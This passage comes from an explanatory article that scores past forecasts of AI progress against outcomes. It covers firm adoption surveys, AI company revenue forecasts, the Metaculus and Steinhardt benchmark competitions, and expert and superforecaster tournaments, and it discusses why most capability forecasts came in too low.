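(2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 25%

Real estimates combine many words, but still depend on knowing how people write without AI. If people have picked up the word from AI and now use it in 1.5% of their own documents, the estimate falls to 0.5/3.5, or 14%. The method also misses every use of AI that produces no text, such as checking parts in a factory.

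### Scored forecasts of the share of firms using AI

The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, so each survey contains a forecast that can be checked against a later survey. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compared these forecasts with actual use for 2023 to 2026. According to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which published the study, the expected share of firms using AI was on average within two percentage points of the actual share.

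Firms overestimated AI adoption at first, then underestimated it for a while. In the third quarter of 2023, their answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. Their later forecasts were close. TechInformed reports that in the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to use AI by the second quarter of 2026, and just over 21% did. AI use in finance and professional services still grew faster than firms in those sectors had expected.

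An average error of two points is about what a persistence forecast, which assumes no change, would have produced in the year to September 2025, when the rate rose by about two points every six months. In the latest comparison, firms' expectations were more accurate than the persistence forecast of 18%. They were also an early sign of a change of pace. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US think tank, observed that expected use began to rise faster in August 2024, about six months before actual use did.

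Firms know their own plans, which gives them an advantage over outside forecasters, but only as far ahead as they plan. Each firm also answers yes or no without giving a probability, so nobody can check calibration. These scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a diffusion curve can predict adoption five years ahead.

### Revenue forecasts and what happened

Forecasts of AI companies' revenue have been much less accurate. They usually predict annualised revenue, which is revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. In a survey at the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of that year. Their median forecast was $16 billion, about half the actual figure of $30.4 billion reported by Epoch AI, even though most of them expected rapid AI progress.

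Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the figure supplied. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, removing roughly half of the error on a logarithmic scale. The other half came from underestimating growth, as many forecasters extrapolated a rate of two or three times a year, while revenue grew 4.8-fold.

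Forecasts for 2026 were too low as well. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year. The total was already $100 billion by July, according to *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The *AI 2027* scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion.

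Todd's own median forecast for leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he thinks may be too high. If his figure covers mainly OpenAI and Anthropic, their revenue would have to more than double between July and December.

All three forecasts covered overlapping groups of companies in the same boom, so their errors are not independent. Still, the errors suggest that forecasters should give very wide ranges for revenue, because a growth multiple that is too high by a factor of 1.5 in each of two years makes the revenue forecast too high by a factor of 2.25, and the same applies to one that is too low.

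The share of firms using AI is easier to predict than revenue, partly because it moves slowly and cannot exceed 100%. Revenue has no such limit, since existing customers can keep spending more. Between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, the Census adoption rate rose from 18% to just over 21%, while the leading AI companies' revenue more than tripled. New business customers in the United States can explain only a small part of that growth, so the rest must have come from heavier use, other countries and consumers. Allen notes that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the current investment in AI. A curve fitted to the number of adopters would not capture how heavily each one uses AI.

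### Revenue as a measure of capability

The AI Futures Project uses revenue to estimate when AI will be able to automate coding. Lifland and colleagues relate the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to its ability score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points:

revenue = present revenue × 10^(points gained / 15)

The forecaster then chooses the revenue a company would have when it first builds an automated coder. The formula converts this revenue into a required ability score, and the rest of the model predicts when AI will reach that score.

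For example, suppose the required revenue is $650 billion, ten times Anthropic's level in September 2026. The company would need 15 more ECI points, which would take a year at the August growth rate of 15 points a year. If the required revenue were $2 trillion, reaching it would take 18 months.

A model that forecasts revenue from AI ability instead of the date can account for slower data centre construction or AI speeding up its own development, because both change how fast ability grows in the model. A simple extrapolation of revenue over time would continue at the old pace. Revenue is also harder to inflate than a benchmark score, since customers have to pay for what they use.

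Choosing the required revenue is the weakest step. Nobody knows how much a company with an automated coder would earn, and it might keep such a system for its own research instead of selling it. This is one reason Lifland and colleagues prefer coding uplift. They also consider time horizons a more direct measure of coding ability than revenue.

Revenue also depends on factors other than AI capability. A company can earn more by using a larger share of its computers to serve customers, raising its margins or taking customers from a competitor. Lifland and colleagues estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario overall, yet the leading company's revenue was 1.7 times the predicted figure. *AI 2027* had forecast lower revenue than the company earned, even though it expected AI to be more capable than it was.

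Companies' growth usually slows as they get larger, so the past relationship may not last. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected a slowdown, so they used a median of five to seven times a year for current growth. At sixfold growth, the two dates in the example move from 12 to 15 months and from 18 to 23 months. Continued tenfold annual growth at this size would be evidence that new models are opening up new markets, but forecasters could not tell from revenue alone whether those models are close to replacing programmers or just useful to many more of them.

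## How human forecasters have scored on AI progress

A long-term study of political forecasting found that experts predicted outcomes less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, cites that finding but gives reasons why forecasts of AI might do better. Long-term progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been very regular, even though nobody can predict individual breakthroughs. The average of many people's forecasts is also usually much more accurate than a single forecast picked at random.

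### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts into one. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear outcomes. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the combined forecast as it stood when each question closed.

Prieto used a version of the log score in which higher is better. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probability density a forecast gave to the actual value and the density of a uniform distribution over the allowed range. A score of 0 means the forecast did no better than chance, and a score of 1 means it gave the outcome twice the uniform density. The AI forecasts averaged 0.70, or 1.6 times the uniform density, compared with 2.17, or 4.5 times, for all numerical questions on Metaculus. About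 70% of the AI forecasts scored above zero.

Prieto concluded that Metaculus had only narrowly beaten chance. Peter Mühlbacher, who worked for Metaculus, disputed this in a comment under Prieto's analysis, citing a perfect forecast for the sum of two dice. A uniform distribution gives each of the 11 possible sums a probability of 9%. The true probabilities of 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12 are lower than that, so even the perfect forecast scores below zero on a third of rolls. Its average score is only 0.19. A low score can therefore mean the outcome was hard to predict. Mühlbacher also noted that many of the AI questions closed more than a year before their outcomes were known, which is unusual for the site. On 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, Metaculus's crowd had a Brier score of 0.207, clearly better than the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast.

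The direction of the errors depended on the subject:

| Category | Typical question | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a machine-learning test | Progress underestimated |
| Computing power | Performance of graphics chips per dollar | Progress overestimated |
| Publications | Number of new arXiv papers in a subfield | Growth overestimated |
| Economic indicators | Market value of technology companies | Slightly overestimated, but consistent with no bias |

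These errors cancelled out, so the 69 forecasts together showed no bias. The overestimates are weak evidence that AI progressed more slowly than expected. Prieto thinks the largest errors on computing power came from price spikes during the pandemic, and that the number of papers over six months may depend mostly on conference deadlines.

Accuracy did not depend on how far ahead the forecast was or how many people contributed. Each question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, probably enough that a few more made little difference. An earlier and smaller Metaculus series, with top forecasters and AI safety experts, averaged a score of 1.77. That may mean choosing the right people matters more than adding people, but the average comes from only 11 questions, which were different from those in the later series.

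### Steinhardt's competition

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through the forecasting platform Hypermind.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
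| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to mislead the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% credible intervals. The best MATH score was 6.9% when they made their forecasts, and they did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. It passed 50% on the day the 2022 question resolved. If that result had come a day later, the 2022 forecast would have looked much better, but the forecasters would have been just as wrong about the pace of progress. By the start of 2025 the best score was 94.8%, according to the Metaculus question *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (Barnett, 2021).

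Low effort is one possible explanation, since the prizes averaged about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide some distributions could be. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record. The score reached in June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

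In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reports better results for the second year. He made his own forecasts in July 2022, and the outcomes a year later fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th percentile of his forecast for MMLU. Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's range included the MATH result but missed the MMLU result by a wide margin.

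Steinhardt had also published his reasoning, so he could check that as well as the forecast itself. He had identified most of the sources of improvement on MATH. However, he forgot that developers would train larger models on more data, which raises scores, and that the next record-holding model might have less specialised mathematical training than the last, which lowers them. These omissions shifted his forecast in opposite directions, so his total was slightly more accurate than his reasoning justified.

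### Experts, superforecasters and simple rules

The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that have resolved so far. Both groups gave low probabilities to what happened in AI:

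| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' probabilities were two to four times as high as the superforecasters'. This could reflect greater knowledge of AI, but the experts were also more optimistic about climate technology, which progressed less than either group forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, the experts by more. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

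The institute also scored two simple algorithms on the same questions, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual experts and superforecasters beat neither, although they did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change forecast, and no evidence that it beat the extended trend.

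Of the exercises described here, only this one scored people against a trend extrapolation on the same questions. Its result combines all subjects, so it does not show whether people or the extrapolation would do better on AI alone. The institute says the algorithms did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. On the AI questions, by contrast, a no-change forecast would have missed all four outcomes in the table.

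### A survey with better benchmark forecasts

The 421 people whose revenue forecasts for 2025 were about half the actual figure did much better on benchmarks. Epoch AI gives these results:

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
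| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was off by ten percentage points on average, a third of the error of a persistence forecast, which assumes no change. People can therefore beat that assumption when a benchmark is improving fast, but the table doesn't show whether they can beat a fitted trend.

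Some participants also gave 80% credible intervals. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of these contained the result, which is close to good calibration. But all the intervals for one benchmark are scored against the same outcome, so hundreds of intervals test calibration on only five events.

Forecasts of AI's wider effects were worse. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for its models' autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three, so these forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time would have scored. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem. The actual figure was about 0.6%, and a persistence forecast of about 0.4% would have been closer.

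The respondents were unusual. Most had found the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of the AI Digest, which ran it, and half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They scored about the same as those who expected such machines to arrive later.

### The expert panel and Todd's scorecard

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute now runs to collect forecasts of AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. No one has formally scored the whole panel yet. Todd, who joined in August 2025, reported the first outcomes by comparing several of its questions with events in October 2026.

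| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most: 4% | 5.7% |

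Individual forecasts varied widely around the averages. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030.

Todd's wider review of 18 months of forecasts concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list. AI appears to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, although fully validating the result could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a large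 gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries.

Todd considers the leaders of AI companies only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months. That error is small in months, but at the upper end progress took three times as long as predicted. The leaders also rarely attach probabilities to their public statements, so nobody can calculate their Brier scores or check their calibration. *2025 in AI predictions* examined a broader set of public predictions about that year and found that most overestimated AI's capabilities. But people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make public predictions, so the set does not represent what most people believed.

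Todd made five forecasts for the panel. Three outcomes fell within his intervals, and progress on the other two was much faster than he forecast. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

### Why most capability forecasts were too low

Some forecasters extended trends from before the acceleration that Epoch AI linked to reasoning models, so their lines were too flat. Even the right kind of curve may not help. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 24% to 40.7% during 2025. Continuing that growth in log odds for another year gives 60% at the end of 2026, but models had already reached 94% by that September. OpenAI measured the 24% itself, and starting from Epoch AI's lower figure of 18.7% raises the forecast only to 67%.

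Others saw the faster trend but did not fully trust it. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Suppose a time horizon doubles every seven months on the old trend and every four on the new one. Over 16 months, it grows fivefold on the old trend, 16-fold on the new one, and ninefold at a growth rate halfway between them. Cotra's forecast of time horizons for 2026 was similarly cautious. This caution is reasonable when both trends are plausible, as long as the credible interval includes both.

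Todd also underestimated gains from low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is comparable to one from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of a correct answer, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. On Cybench, some respondents ignored the trend and reasoned only that the tasks were hard. Many also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability.

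Ambiguous questions make it hard to tell how far off a forecast was. The best MATH score was 69.6% in June 2023, but GPT-4 reached 84.3% that August by running code. In the comments on Steinhardt's results, readers disagreed about whether the higher score counted on Metaculus, because the rule against calculators appeared in a comment and not in the question. If it didn't count, forecasters look less pessimistic. The size of the error in *AI 2027* also depends on which version of its forecast is graded. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* finds that METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the *AI 2027* model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the published graph, which contained an error.

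One question asked the expert panel what share of its members would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average answer was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected its report. Someone certain that progress will be moderate could still answer 23% if they expect that share of the panel to call it rapid. Ambiguities like this one can push a score in either direction, so they do not explain why so many capability forecasts were too low.

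### Many questions, few independent tests

The number of low forecasts exaggerates the evidence that forecasters are biased. If n forecast errors all have the same correlation ρ with each other, their average is only as informative as the average of this many independent errors:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Mathematical Olympiad all depend on progress in language models, so forecast errors on them are probably strongly correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, four questions count as 1.6 independent ones and 40 count as 1.95, and adding more can never bring the total above two.

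Correlated errors make it harder to tell whether forecasters are systematically too pessimistic. Suppose an unbiased forecaster's median is equally likely to be too high or too low on each question. With four independent questions, the chance that all four medians are too low is 1 in 16. If the errors are normally distributed and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance rises to 1 in 5. For ten questions, it is about 1 in 1,000 without correlation and 1 in 11 with it.

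Misses in different periods are better evidence that forecasters expect too little progress, because they can have different causes. The errors of 2022 came before reasoning models existed, and progress in 2026 again exceeded most forecasts. But the benchmark forecasts for 2025 were fairly accurate, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress that year than occurred. The record therefore shows that forecasters repeatedly missed accelerations, but not that they always expect too little.

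Correlation also affects the ranking of forecasters. While AI keeps beating expectations, whoever expects the fastest progress will usually score best, whether or not they understand it better. The experts' lead over superforecasters on AI, and the apparent success of company leaders, could partly reflect optimism that happened to be right for the period. A slowdown would test this, because the same optimism would then lower their scores.

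A fixed upward correction to future forecasts would be risky for the same reason. In 2023, Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress up to then, but he expected that forecasters had already learned from this. Forecasters can also overcorrect. The best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 25% when OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it.
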